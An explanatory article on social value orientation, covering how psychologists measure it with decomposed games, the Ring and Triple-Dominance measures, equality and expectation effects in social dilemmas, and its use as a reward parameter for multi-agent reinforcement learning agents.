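# Social value orientation: the human trait and the reward parameter in learning agents

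## Allocation choices, social dilemmas and reward

Social value orientation (SVO) is the weight a person gives to someone else's outcomes relative to their own. Social psychologists have measured it since the late 1960s, usually by asking people to choose how much money or how many points they and a stranger will get. Since about 2019, engineers have also built it into artificial agents as a parameter in the reward the agents learn to maximize.

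In an example from Greiff, Ackermann and Murphy's *Playing a Game or Making a Decision?* (2018), a person can take 100 and leave a stranger 50, or take 85 and give the stranger 85 as well. The even split costs the chooser 15 and gives the stranger another 35. Anyone who cares only about their own payment takes the 100. If a chooser maximizes their own payment plus some weight times the stranger's, they pick the even split only if that weight is at least 15/35, or about 0.43. The stranger makes no move, so the chooser doesn't have to predict what the stranger will do or worry about retaliation. Psychologists call this kind of choice a decomposed game.

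One such choice does not show which motive led to it. The even split has both the larger total (170 against 150) and the smaller gap (0 against 50), so a joint-gain maximizer, who wants the largest total however it is divided, and an inequality-averse chooser, who wants the smallest gap, would both take it. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, point out that earlier measures did not separate these two motives, and they wrote extra items for their own instrument, the SVO Slider Measure, to distinguish them.

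### Four types and an angle

*Development of Prosocial, Individualistic, and Competitive Orientations* (Van Lange, Otten and colleagues, 1997) defines SVO as "stable preferences for certain patterns of outcomes for oneself and others". Researchers usually name four idealized patterns. An altruistic person wants the most for the other, a prosocial person wants the most for both together (many definitions add equality), an individualistic person wants the most for themselves, and a competitive person wants the largest advantage over the other.

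Van Lange and colleagues give a three-option example:

- 480 points for oneself and 80 for the other
- 540 for oneself and 280 for the other
- 480 for each

The individualist chooses 540 points for themselves and 280 for the other person. The competitor chooses 480 and 80, giving up 60 points to widen their lead from 260 to 400. The prosocial person chooses 480 each. An altruist would make the same choice, so this item cannot distinguish altruists from prosocial people.

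An angle, θ, places all four types on one scale. On a graph with one's own outcome on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical, θ is the direction in which the person would most like to move, measured from the horizontal. An angle of 0° is individualistic, 45° is prosocial, and 90° is altruistic. Angles below 0° are competitive, and at −45° the person cares only about the size of their lead over the other. The tangent of θ is the weight on the other's outcome divided by the weight on one's own, so it is zero at 0°, one at 45°, and grows without limit as θ approaches 90°. The break-even weight of 15/35 in the opening example corresponds to about 23°. Griesinger and Livingston introduced this geometry in 1973, with a single parameter for the relative weight a person puts on the two outcomes.

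The types are points on a continuum, and people are not spread evenly along it. Murphy and colleagues gave three different measures to 56 people at a European university and, averaging over the measures, classed about 59 percent as prosocial and 35 percent as individualistic. Competitive and unclassifiable people each made up 3 to 4 percent. This leaves no altruists, although engineers quite often program agents of that type.

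### Social dilemmas

The stranger could also choose from the same two options, with each person receiving the sum of what both choices assign to them. If both pick the even split, each gets 85 + 85 = 170. If both pick the other option, each gets 100 + 50 = 150. If they differ, the one who took the 100 gets 100 + 85 = 185 and the other gets 85 + 50 = 135. Taking the 100 therefore earns a person 15 more whatever the other does, but if both take it, each gets 20 less than if both had picked the even split.

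This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dawes (1974) tells the story behind the name in *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-Making*. The police hold two bank robbers whom they cannot convict without a confession. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves ten years. If both confess, both serve five years. If neither confesses, both serve one. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever his partner does, so both confess and serve five years when they could have served one.

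Dawes defines social dilemmas in general by the same two features. Every player has a choice that gives them the best result whatever the others do, but if everyone makes that choice, they all end up with a result they like less than another they could have had. Dawes had overpopulation and pollution in mind. In a three-person example, each player secretly puts a blue or a red poker chip in an envelope. A blue chip earns its owner $1 and doesn't affect the others. A red chip earns its owner $2 and costs each of the other two $1. A player always does $1 better by choosing red, but if all three choose red, they each end up with nothing instead of the $1 they would each have earned if all had chosen blue.

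Behavior in such a game is an unreliable guide to a person's orientation because, as Greiff and colleagues explain, it depends on what the person expects the other player to do as well as on their preferences. As an example of strange expectations, they cite an experiment by Shafir and Tversky. In a quarter of the response patterns, people defected when they knew the other player's choice, whether it was to defect or cooperate, but cooperated when they did not know it. One explanation is a kind of magical thinking, in which people act as if their own cooperation could bring about the other's. Measured orientation predicts play only weakly. When Murphy and colleagues had 100 people complete the slider measure and then play a single anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma, the correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.239.

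In some Prisoner's Dilemmas, defection brings the same extra amount whether or not the other player cooperates. In the example above, that amount is 15 (185 − 170 and 150 − 135). Dawes calls such games separable, because each move gives one fixed amount to the player who makes it and another to the other player, and each player's result is the sum of what they receive from the two moves. Three groups of researchers, including Messick and McClintock, noticed this independently between 1966 and 1968. Because these games are separable, an experimenter can split them and show people only their own allocation choice, which is why that choice is called a decomposed game.

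Showing participants only the payoffs from their own choices does not by itself remove the other player. Greiff and colleagues observe that if both people choose and the experimenter pairs them, they are still playing the full game, with its strategic side hidden. Only a passive recipient completely removes expectations about what the other person will do. Established measures do not always meet this condition. Van Lange and colleagues told participants that the other was a stranger they would never knowingly meet, but also that this stranger would be making choices too.

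### From the given to the effective matrix

*Interpersonal Relations* (Kelley and Thibaut, 1978) gave an influential account of what people in a dilemma respond to if they do not simply maximize their own payoff. The book set out what psychologists call interdependence theory, which distinguishes a game's given matrix, the payoffs as the rules state them, from its effective matrix, the payoffs as the player values them. Players transform the given matrix into the effective matrix according to what they care about, then act on the result.

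The table below does this for the game just described. The third column is the given matrix, and the columns to its right show how four kinds of player would value each outcome.

| Own choice | Other's choice | Payoffs (own, other's) | Prosocial: the sum | Altruistic: the other's payoff | Competitive: own minus other's | Inequality-averse: minus the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85/85 | 85/85 | 170, 170 | 340 | 170 | 0 | 0 |
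| 100/50 | 85/85 | 185, 135 | 320 | 135 | 50 | −50 |
| 85/85 | 100/50 | 135, 185 | 320 | 185 | −50 | −50 |
| 100/50 | 100/50 | 150, 150 | 300 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

If the partner picks the even split, the prosocial player values the even split at 340 and taking the 100 at 320. If the partner takes the 100, the values are 320 and 300. The prosocial player therefore prefers the even split in both cases and no longer faces a dilemma. The altruist also prefers the even split, by larger margins. For the competitor, the advantage of taking the 100 grows from 15 to 50.

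The inequality-averse player does best by matching the partner, and so must guess what the partner will do before choosing. Someone who takes the 100 in this game may be selfish, or may dislike unequal results and expect the partner to take the 100 too. No angle can produce the inequality-averse player's column, because an angle is a pair of fixed weights on the two payoffs. In a separable game, moving from the even split to the 100 always adds 15 to one's own payoff and takes 35 from the other's, so a player with fixed weights prefers the same option whatever the partner does. An angle therefore leaves out any motive that depends on comparing the two payoffs.

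Kelley and Thibaut's transformation is also broader than SVO. In *Accommodation Processes in Close Relationships*, Rusbult, Verette and colleagues (1991) studied how people respond when a partner is rude or neglectful. They list feelings about the partner, long-term goals, social norms and enduring dispositions among the things that shape the effective matrix. In their first two studies, people were less willing to respond constructively when social concern was reduced and when the partners depended on each other less. SVO is the enduring disposition on that list, or the part of it that shows when the other person is a stranger. Rusbult and colleagues also explain that in laboratory games, researchers attribute departures from what pure self-interest would predict to a transformed matrix. Because researchers infer the effective matrix from choices and can't observe it directly, a participant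 who misread the instructions would also seem to have one.

### Reward in learning agents

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, the agent, through the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment and chooses an action using a rule called its policy. The environment returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time. In a common class of methods, an action becomes more likely if the outcome was better than the agent predicted, and less likely if it was worse. The agent never gets a list of correct actions, so what it learns depends heavily on the reward, and Kevin Murphy (2024) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning* that the user must define it.

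Designers often add a term to the reward that the environment supplies. Murphy writes this as r′ = r + F, where r is the original reward and F is the added term, and warns that F can change which policy is best. For example, a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to tap it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Designers who only want to speed up learning can avoid this by giving F a mathematical form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. A social term, however, is added in order to change the best policy.

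When several agents learn in one environment, each has its own policy and reward, but what happens to it depends on what all of them do. Social dilemmas also arise here, over hundreds of steps. In Clean Up, a simulated game that many researchers use, agents earn reward by eating apples. The apples stop growing unless some agents leave the orchard to clean a nearby river, which earns them nothing. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) note in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that agents that learn only from their own reward fail to cooperate in games like this. A common remedy is to add a term to each agent's reward that depends on how the others are doing. Some designers penalize unequal rewards, while others use SVO. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses the simplest form of SVO, with one weight on the agent's own reward and another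 on the reward of the others.

When there is more than one other agent, the designer also has to decide how to combine their rewards. Mohamed and colleagues take the mean. The choice matters in Dawes's poker chip game, where switching from blue to red gains a player $1 and costs each of the two others $1. A player at 45°, who gives equal weight to their own reward and the others', is indifferent between the chips if the others' losses are averaged, but chooses blue if the losses are added to make $2.

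In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) describe this set-up in terms from interdependence theory. The environment's reward corresponds to the given matrix, and the reward with the social term included corresponds to the effective matrix. In their first experiments, they fixed the orientation of every agent in a population at 0°, 45° or 90° before training.

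A psychologist infers a person's angle from the choices the person makes, whereas an engineer sets an agent's angle before training and then observes what choices the agent learns to make. The person's angle is therefore an estimate, which may be wrong, and researchers can dispute what it measures. The agent's angle is known exactly, but its trained behavior may not match that angle, because behavior also depends on the environment, the other agents and how well training went.

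Van Lange and colleagues found that prosocial people reported more siblings, especially sisters, and that prosocials were more common among middle-aged and older adults than among young ones. They take this as a sign that experience with other people shapes a person's orientation. The evidence is correlational, and the age comparison could reflect differences between generations. By contrast, experience with others cannot shape an agent's orientation if the designer fixes its angle.

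To compute a social term, an agent normally reads the other agents' rewards directly. A participant in a decomposed game comes close to this, because the experimenter prints the stranger's payment on the page, but in ordinary life nobody can see how rewarding an experience is for someone else. Mohamed and colleagues therefore object to giving agents direct access to each other's rewards. Each of their agents instead learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it observes happening to the others, to estimate what it would have earned in their place. These agents learned to cooperate in all three games tested, though in Commons Harvest, agents with access to the true rewards still produced more in total.

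## 1968 to 1997: motives measured as an angle

A person who wants to earn as much as possible and a person who wants to beat the other player will both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Against a cooperator, defecting raises one's own payoff from 3 to 5 and one's lead from 0 to 5. Against a defector, it raises one's own payoff from 0 to 1 and turns a deficit of 5 into a tie. The motive for cooperating is just as hard to infer, since a cooperator may care about the total payoff or may only hope that the partner will cooperate in later rounds.

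To find out which motives lay behind such choices, the psychologists David Messick and Charles McClintock used decomposed games in *Motivational Bases of Choice in Experimental Games* (1968). In these games, the other person's move no longer matters, and the experimenter can pick payoffs that make the motives conflict. They compared three motives: own gain, joint gain (the total) and relative gain (one's lead over the other person).

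Two choices can distinguish individualists, who maximize their own gain, from joint-gain maximizers and from competitors, who maximize their lead over the other person. The first choice is between 100 for oneself with 50 for a stranger, and 85 for each. Only a joint-gain maximizer takes the even split. The second is between 100 for oneself with 80 for the stranger, and 90 with 40 for the stranger. Only a competitor takes the 90, giving up 10 to widen the lead from 20 to 50. An individualist takes the 100 both times.

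A single choice between two options cannot isolate an individualist. If s is one's own payoff and o is the other person's, the total is s + o and the lead is s − o, and these add up to 2s. An option with both the larger total and the larger lead must therefore also have the larger own payoff, so own gain can never favor one option while the other two motives both favor the other. An experimenter needs either several two-option games or one game with three options.

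The same dilemma can be split into many different decomposed games. If two people each choose between 85/85 and 100/50 (own payoff first), their combined payoffs are the same as if each had chosen between 0/170 and 15/135. Dean Pruitt found that people cooperated more under some splits of a Prisoner's Dilemma than with the ordinary matrix, and less under another. Fixed weights on the two payoffs can't explain this, because the difference between the two options is the same in every split.

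### Griesinger and Livingston's geometry

By 1973 psychologists had a short list of motives and a way to test for each. Griesinger and Livingston replaced the list with an angle and showed that each earlier motive corresponded to a particular value of it. They also ran an experiment, which they judged to support the measure's validity and reliability.

In this model, an option is a point on the graph of a person's own payoff s and the other person's payoff o, and a motive is a direction θ. The option's value to the person is the distance from the origin to the point's perpendicular projection onto a line drawn from the origin in direction θ. The person prefers the option with the greatest value.

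The weighted-sum formula follows in three steps. The point lies at a distance v = √(s² + o²) from the origin, at an angle φ whose tangent is o/s. The angle between the point and the motive is φ − θ, so the projection has length v cos(φ − θ). Expanding the cosine gives v cos φ cos θ + v sin φ sin θ, and since v cos φ is s and v sin φ is o, the value of the option is

U = s cos θ + o sin θ

At 45° both weights are about 0.71, and at −45° the second weight is about −0.71. Engineers later used the same expression in the rewards of learning agents.

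Adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by a positive number, changes no choices, so only the direction of the difference between the options matters. The break-even angle between 100/50 and 85/85, about 23°, is perpendicular to the line joining the two points. A choice between two options therefore shows only which half of the circle a person's θ lies in. Any half-circle that includes both 45° and −45° also includes 0°, so no two-option game can separate people at 0° from people at both 45° and −45°.

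MacCoun and Polcz (2017), in *Social Propensities*, go beyond the four usual types and label eight directions at intervals of 45°. A "martyr", at 135°, gives up their own payoff to benefit the other person. A "masochistic" person, at 180°, cares only about reducing their own payoff, and a "sadistic" one, at −90°, cares only about reducing the other's. MacCoun and Polcz prefer the older names for strategies, such as MaxJoint for maximizing the total, because weighting the two payoffs equally is only one of many ways to be prosocial.

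Projection also assumes that a person always trades their own payoff for someone else's at the same rate, so another 10 points for a stranger are worth the same to them whether the stranger has nothing or thousands. MacCoun and Polcz describe several alternative rules based on need. Under the simplest, a person maximizes their own outcome until the other's position falls below zero, and then maximizes the other's. Under another, the weight on the other's outcome grows as the other's position gets worse. Under either rule, a person's θ would depend on the other's position.

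### One Prisoner's Dilemma at different angles

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 for its Prisoner's Dilemma. The weighted-sum formula turns this given matrix into a different effective matrix for each θ.

| Own choice | Partner's choice | Payoffs (own, other's) | Value at 0° | Value at 25° | Value at 45° |
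|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 3.99 | 4.24 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5, 0 | 5 | 4.53 | 3.54 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 | 0 | 2.11 | 3.54 |
| Defect | Defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.41 |

If the partner cooperates, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 2 (from 5 to 3) and raises the partner's by 3 (from 0 to 3). Cooperating is then the better choice when 3 sin θ > 2 cos θ, or tan θ > 2/3, which means θ is above about 33.7°. If the partner defects, cooperating lowers the player's payoff by only 1 and raises the partner's by 4, so it is the better choice when tan θ > 1/4, or θ is above about 14°.

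Below 14° the player defects whatever the partner does, and above 33.7° the player always cooperates. In between, the player wants to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. If both players are in this range, the effective game is Chicken, named after two drivers who race toward each other. Each wants to go straight while the other swerves, but the worst result is when neither swerves. The column for 25° has this pattern, with 4.53 for defecting alone, 3.99 for mutual cooperation, 2.11 for cooperating alone and 1.33 for mutual defection.

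Designers who use only the standard types rarely choose angles between 14° and 33.7°. Madhushani and colleagues trained agents at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, all outside that range. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of what their partner did, as expected from the two thresholds.

With other payoffs, an intermediate angle can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, where each player has a safe option and a cooperative one that gives a higher payoff only if the other player also cooperates. Each player therefore wants to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, which is the reverse of Chicken.

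Write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. The two thresholds are then

- with a cooperating partner, tan θ = (T − R) / (R − S)
- with a defecting partner, tan θ = (P − S) / (T − P)

Some angle yields a Stag hunt only if the first threshold is lower than the second. Cross-multiplying gives (T − R)(T − P) < (P − S)(R − S). After expanding both sides and dividing by T − S, this reduces to

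R + P > S + T

For the payoffs above, R + P is 4 and S + T is 5, so the condition fails and no angle produces a Stag hunt. Raising P from 1 to 2.5 would satisfy it. The first threshold would stay at 33.7°, the second would rise to 45°, and the angles between them would produce a Stag hunt.

If the two sums are equal, the game is separable and the thresholds coincide. MacCoun and Polcz use such a game, with R = 8, S = 0, T = 12 and P = 4. Both thresholds are at about 26.6°, and a player switches there directly from always defecting to always cooperating.

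These thresholds are another reason not to infer a person's orientation from one dilemma. Someone at 25° would cooperate in the game made from the 85/85 and 100/50 options, where the threshold is about 23°, and defect in MacCoun and Polcz's game. In the game with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the same person would do the opposite of what they expected their partner to do.

Probably few people behave like that last player. Summarizing earlier experiments, Van Lange and colleagues write that prosocial people tend to cooperate unless others fail to reciprocate. In a single round with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, no θ makes a player cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Over repeated rounds, a player might do so to discourage the partner from defecting, but the formula doesn't include that strategic motive.

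### The Ring Measure

To estimate θ itself, a researcher needs choices that divide the circle at many angles. Wim Liebrand's Ring Measure, from 1984, uses 24 choices, each between two neighboring points from a set of 24 spaced evenly around a circle. The circle is centered on a payoff of zero for both people, so some options involve losses. Liebrand and McClintock published a computerized version in 1988.

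One item in UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values* offers a choice between gaining $14.50 while the other person loses $3.90, and gaining $13.00 while the other person loses $7.00. The $7.00 is probably a slip for $7.50, which would place both options on a circle with a radius of $15, at −15° and −30°. With that correction, a person who takes the second option gives up $1.50 to make the other person lose another $3.60. All the points are equally far from the center, so the weighted-sum formula predicts that in every pair, a person with a fixed θ prefers the option whose angle is closer to θ. Here, it predicts the second option only for people whose θ is below about −22.5°, halfway between the two angles.

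To score the answers, the researcher adds up the 24 amounts the participant chose for themselves and, separately, the 24 amounts they chose for the other person. The two totals define an arrow from the center of the graph, and the arrow's angle is the estimate of θ. The tangent of this angle is the other person's total divided by the participant's own total. The signs of the totals also matter, because a gain of 10 for both people and a loss of 10 for both give the same ratio but opposite directions.

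The length of the arrow shows how consistent a person's choices are. Every point on the circle appears in two questions. A perfectly consistent individualist chooses the point at 0° twice, never chooses the point at 180°, and chooses each of the others once. Those other 22 points cancel out in opposite pairs, which leaves an arrow at 0° whose length is twice the radius, or $30 on the $15 circle. Someone who answers at random typically produces an arrow about a third as long. Researchers set aside people whose arrows are too short and sort the rest into eight categories, each covering 45° of the circle.

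Except for exact ties, perfectly consistent people can only get scores that are multiples of 15°. A person whose true angle is 20° makes the same 24 choices as one whose true angle is 15°. Scores between these multiples come mostly from inconsistent answers, so the measure is less fine-grained than it looks.

The consistency check also assumes that a consistent person favors a single direction. Someone who always picks the option with the smaller gap between the two payoffs moves toward equal gains (45°) when the options are near that side of the circle, and toward equal losses (225°) when they are near the opposite side. Their 24 choices add up to an arrow of length zero, so a researcher applying the check would discard them as noise, although the person followed one rule throughout. Where both people stand to gain, inequality-averse choosers and joint-gain maximizers pick the same points.

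Some evidence suggests that motives assessed beforehand are related to behavior in larger groups. Liebrand (1984), in *The effect of social motives, communication and group size on behaviour*, classified people as altruistic, cooperative, individualistic or competitive, then had them draw on a shared resource in groups of seven or twenty. What they took in one round changed the payoffs available in later rounds. Competitive people took the most, followed by individualists, who also took more than the average. Cooperative and altruistic people took the least. Competitive people expected others to take less than they themselves intended to, while altruists expected others to take more, so these beliefs may explain some of the difference in behavior.

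### The Triple-Dominance Measure

Sorting people into only three groups takes fewer questions. Van Lange and colleagues used nine decomposed games from earlier research, a set that other researchers came to call the Triple-Dominance Measure. Each game has three options, one with the largest payoff for oneself, one with the largest lead over the other person, and one with the largest total. With a third option, the experimenter can separate own gain from the other two motives in one game. The points were imaginary, and the researchers asked participants to treat them as valuable to both parties.

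Three of the nine items appear below. The last column gives the value of θ above which the prosocial option scores higher than the individualistic one under the weighted-sum formula.

| Competitive option (own, other's) | Individualistic option | Prosocial option | Prosocial above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510, 110 | 560, 300 | 510, 510 | 13.4° |
| 480, 80 | 540, 280 | 480, 480 | 16.7° |
| 500, 100 | 560, 300 | 490, 490 | 20.2° |

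Van Lange and colleagues assigned a person to a category if at least six of the nine choices fitted it. Someone choosing at random would have about a 13 percent chance of being assigned to a category. In their first study, of 573 people on an Amsterdam campus, 248 counted as prosocial, 164 as individualistic and 46 as competitive, and 115 (20 percent) were unclassified. In their second and third studies, 12 and 14 percent were unclassified.

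If everyone chose by the weighted-sum formula without error, almost nobody would be unclassified. Four of the nine items switch from the individualistic to the prosocial option at 16.7°, three switch at smaller angles and two at larger ones. So anyone above 16.7° gives at least seven prosocial answers, and anyone a little below it gives six individualistic answers. The border between individualistic and competitive answers works the same way at −16.7°. The unclassified people must have been inconsistent or have followed some rule other than fixed weights, and the six-of-nine criterion doesn't distinguish between these explanations. MacCoun and Polcz allow for inconsistency with a "clarity" parameter, which sets how reliably a person acts on a rule.

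The points were imaginary, so people might have been generous with them just to look good. Van Lange and colleagues checked for this in their second study with twelve true-or-false questions about socially desirable behavior, and found no significant link with orientation. The test was fairly weak, because the study had only 136 participants and their answers to the twelve questions had low internal consistency (0.49, lower than the researchers would have liked).

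The three categories discard most of what an angle records. Moving from 16° to 17° changes four of the nine answers and reclassifies a person from individualist to prosocial, while moving from 21° to 90° changes none of them. Altruists, joint-gain maximizers and inequality-averse choosers all give the same nine answers. Murphy and colleagues argue that researchers who reduce orientation to categories give up statistical power for no good reason.

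The labels also differ slightly in meaning between measures. On the Ring Measure, the border between individualistic and cooperative is 22.5°, so a perfectly consistent person at 20° would count as an individualist. The same person would give eight prosocial answers out of nine on the Triple-Dominance Measure.

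## 1970 to 2018: equality, expectations and reciprocity

The Triple-Dominance Measure cannot distinguish joint-gain maximizers from inequality-averse choosers, but the two choose differently when equality lowers the total. Suppose someone can take 100 and give a stranger either 100 or 150. A joint-gain maximizer gives 150, since they receive 100 either way. An inequality-averse chooser gives 100, and so does a competitor.

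### Equality as a third term

In 1999 the psychologist Paul Van Lange proposed what he called an integrative model of SVO, in which prosocial people pursue both joint gain and equality. The model gives a person three weights: one on their own outcome, one on the other's, and one on equality between them. Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013), in *Reciprocity as an individual difference*, write a utility of this kind as

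U = s + αo − β|s − o|

As before, s is one's own payoff and o is the other's. The weight on the other's payoff is α, and β is how strongly the person dislikes a gap between the two payoffs in either direction. If β is zero, the formula ranks options exactly as the weighted-sum formula does, with α equal to tan θ.

The table below applies it to the two allocations above, for a person with α = 0.5 and β = 0.6.

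| Allocation (own, other's) | Value without the equality term | Penalty for the gap | Value with the equality term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 100, 150 | 175 | 30 | 145 |

The third term reverses the choice. In the weighted-sum formula, only someone with a negative θ would deny the stranger 50 points when their own payoff stayed the same, so a researcher who fitted an angle to this choice would call the person competitive. But when the same person chooses between 85/85 and 100/50, they value the options at 127.5 and 95 and take the even split. That implies a θ above 23°, so no single angle fits both choices.

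People seem to be motivated by both equality and joint gain. Ackermann and colleagues classified 70 of 144 participants as prosocial and gave them further items, from the slider measure, that separate the two motives. Forty-five leaned toward equality and 25 toward joint gain, but only three chose equality with perfect consistency. *A New Look at the Theory of Social Value Orientations* (2008) puts equality at the center of the prosocial orientation, which fits the majority here but not the 25 who leaned toward joint gain.

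It is less clear that a concern for equality distinguishes prosocial people from others. In two experiments, van den Bergh, Dewitte and de Cremer (2006), in *Are prosocials unique in their egalitarianism?*, found that individualists also demanded equal outcomes when their results depended on someone else. The researchers had expected people with different orientations to respond differently to an unequal distribution. They suggest that fairness norms may override orientation. If so, β depends at least partly on the situation, and a value measured in one setting may not hold in another.

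The equality term also changes how a person plays a social dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the person with α = 0.5 and β = 0.6 values the outcomes as follows.

| Own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Defect | 2 | 1.5 |

This person wants to match the partner's move, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. No value of θ produces that preference with these payoffs. The person does better by cooperating if the chance that the partner will cooperate is above 4/9, or about 44 percent. Two people with identical weights can therefore make opposite choices because one is more optimistic about the partner.

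### What cooperators and competitors expect

Kelley and Stahelski (1970), in *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, drew on earlier Prisoner's Dilemma experiments to argue that competitors believe other people are uniformly competitive, while cooperators believe that people vary. Psychologists call this the triangle hypothesis because, on a chart of people's own orientation against the orientations they expect in others, the expectations span the whole range for cooperators and narrow to a point for competitors.

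Kelley and Stahelski attributed the difference to what each type experiences in play. A cooperator who meets a competitor soon starts to defect in self-defense, so over many encounters the competitor sees little but defection. A cooperator meets some people who cooperate back and some who do not. The competitor's belief fits their experience, but their own behavior helped produce that experience. Psychologists had previously explained such beliefs almost entirely as projection, in which people attribute their own motives to others.

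The evidence was mixed from early on. Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart (1981), who tested the hypothesis in *Role enactment versus typology*, judged that previous tests had left its validity in some doubt. Two rival accounts are based on projection. In one, people of every orientation assume others resemble them. In the other, called the cone model, everyone does this but individualists do it most, perhaps because people generally overestimate how selfish others are.

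The triangle hypothesis and the cone model make different predictions about who expects the least variety in other people's social orientations. Aksoy and Weesie (2012), in *Beliefs about the social orientations of others*, tested this by estimating two weights for each participant, one on the other person's outcome and one on the absolute difference between the two people's outcomes. They also estimated the average and spread of the weights that each participant expected other people to have. Participants with higher weights expected higher weights in others. Those with weights near zero, the individualists, expected less variety than competitors or cooperators, as the cone model predicts.

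This result may be compatible with Kelley and Stahelski's findings. Many of the older experiments asked participants to choose between a cooperative and a competitive goal, so people who cared only about their own payoff had to pick one of the two. If most of them picked the competitive goal, the "competitors" with uniform expectations included many individualists. Kelley and Stahelski's explanation is harder to defend, because a history of provoking others should make the expectations of true competitors the most uniform.

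#### How much of cooperation runs through expectations

*Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) is the largest test of whether orientation and expectations are correlated. It is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, and covers 33 studies with 4,793 participants. Each study measured people's orientation and asked how much cooperation they expected from others in a social dilemma. Many of the studies group individualists and competitors together as "proselfs".

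Prosocial people expected more cooperation than proselfs did, by an average of about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d = 0.405). If expectations follow a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen prosocial person expects more cooperation than a randomly chosen proself does about 61 percent of the time.

| Comparison | Studies | Participants | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
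| Prosocials and proselfs | 33 | 4,793 | 0.405 | 0.329 to 0.481 |
| Prosocials and individualists | 20 | 2,686 | 0.402 | 0.319 to 0.485 |
| Prosocials and competitors | 13 | 1,362 | 0.481 | 0.197 to 0.764 |
| Individualists and competitors | 13 | 726 | −0.022 | −0.349 to 0.306 |

The last row does not establish that individualists and competitors have the same expectations of others. Competitors are rare, and the 13 studies included only about 130, more than half of them from two studies. Pletzer and colleagues also point out that their data cannot be used to decide between the triangle hypothesis and its rivals. Those theories concern the motives people expect in others, but individualists and competitors will both defect in a social dilemma, so expecting defection does not show which motive a person expects.

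The main estimate leaves out 15 studies that used the older goal question, because choosing a goal for a game is too much like choosing a move in it. Two of these were Kelley and Stahelski's, with effect sizes of 0.99 and 0.39. Including all 15 would have raised the overall figure to 0.644. The true figure could also be lower than the main estimate if studies are missing. One standard correction for unpublished results lowers the estimate to 0.300, although the 12 unpublished studies that Pletzer and colleagues did obtain showed the same effect as the published ones.

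Pletzer and colleagues then asked how much of the link between orientation and cooperation runs through expectations. They pooled three correlations:

- 0.207 between orientation and expectations
- 0.626 between expectations and cooperation
- 0.317 between orientation and cooperation

Among people of the same orientation, the standardized effect of expectations on cooperation is about 0.585. Multiplying this by 0.207 gives 0.121, the indirect effect of orientation on cooperation through expectations. This is about 38 percent of the total effect of 0.317, and the remaining 0.196 is the direct effect.

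The overall correlation between social value orientation and cooperation depends on whether researchers pay participants. *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009), an earlier meta-analysis, found an average correlation of 0.30, but it was 0.39 when participants were not paid and 0.23 when they were.

The 38 percent figure also depends on the assumption that expectations lead to cooperation. People may instead decide what to do and then justify it, with defectors telling themselves that their partner would have defected too. The three correlations fit this order just as well. If orientation affects cooperation and cooperation affects expectations, then by the same calculation about 95 percent of the link between orientation and expectations runs through cooperation, and the direct effect is only 0.01.

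Pletzer and colleagues accept that their data cannot establish the direction of causation, and defend their choice with other research. In experiments, raising people's expectations also raises their cooperation. In a meta-analysis of 104 studies, expectations were as closely related to cooperation when researchers asked about them before the decision as when they asked afterward. The experiments are good evidence that expectations have some effect. The timing result is weaker evidence, since people may have decided before researchers asked about their expectations. Causation probably runs in both directions, in which case 38 percent is too high.

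### How each type responds to a partner

Once play begins, evidence of how a stranger behaves replaces expectations. In 1975 Kuhlman and Marshello had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against programmed partners. One always cooperated, one always defected, and one played tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's previous move. According to Pletzer and colleagues, prosocial people cooperated at high rates unless the partner always defected, individualists cooperated only with tit-for-tat, and competitors defected against everyone.

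A fixed angle can explain two of these three patterns. With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, a player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 30 points over ten rounds, while one who always defects earns 14. An individualist at 0° therefore has a selfish reason to cooperate with tit-for-tat, but no reason to cooperate with a partner whose moves never change. A competitor at −45° never gains a larger lead by cooperating with any of the three partners.

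Prosocial people stopped cooperating with a partner who always defected. A 45° orientation does not explain this, because someone at 45° would keep cooperating. Prosocial people may have disliked the growing gap, cared less about a partner who kept exploiting them, or hoped to teach the partner a lesson. A repeated game cannot separate these motives.

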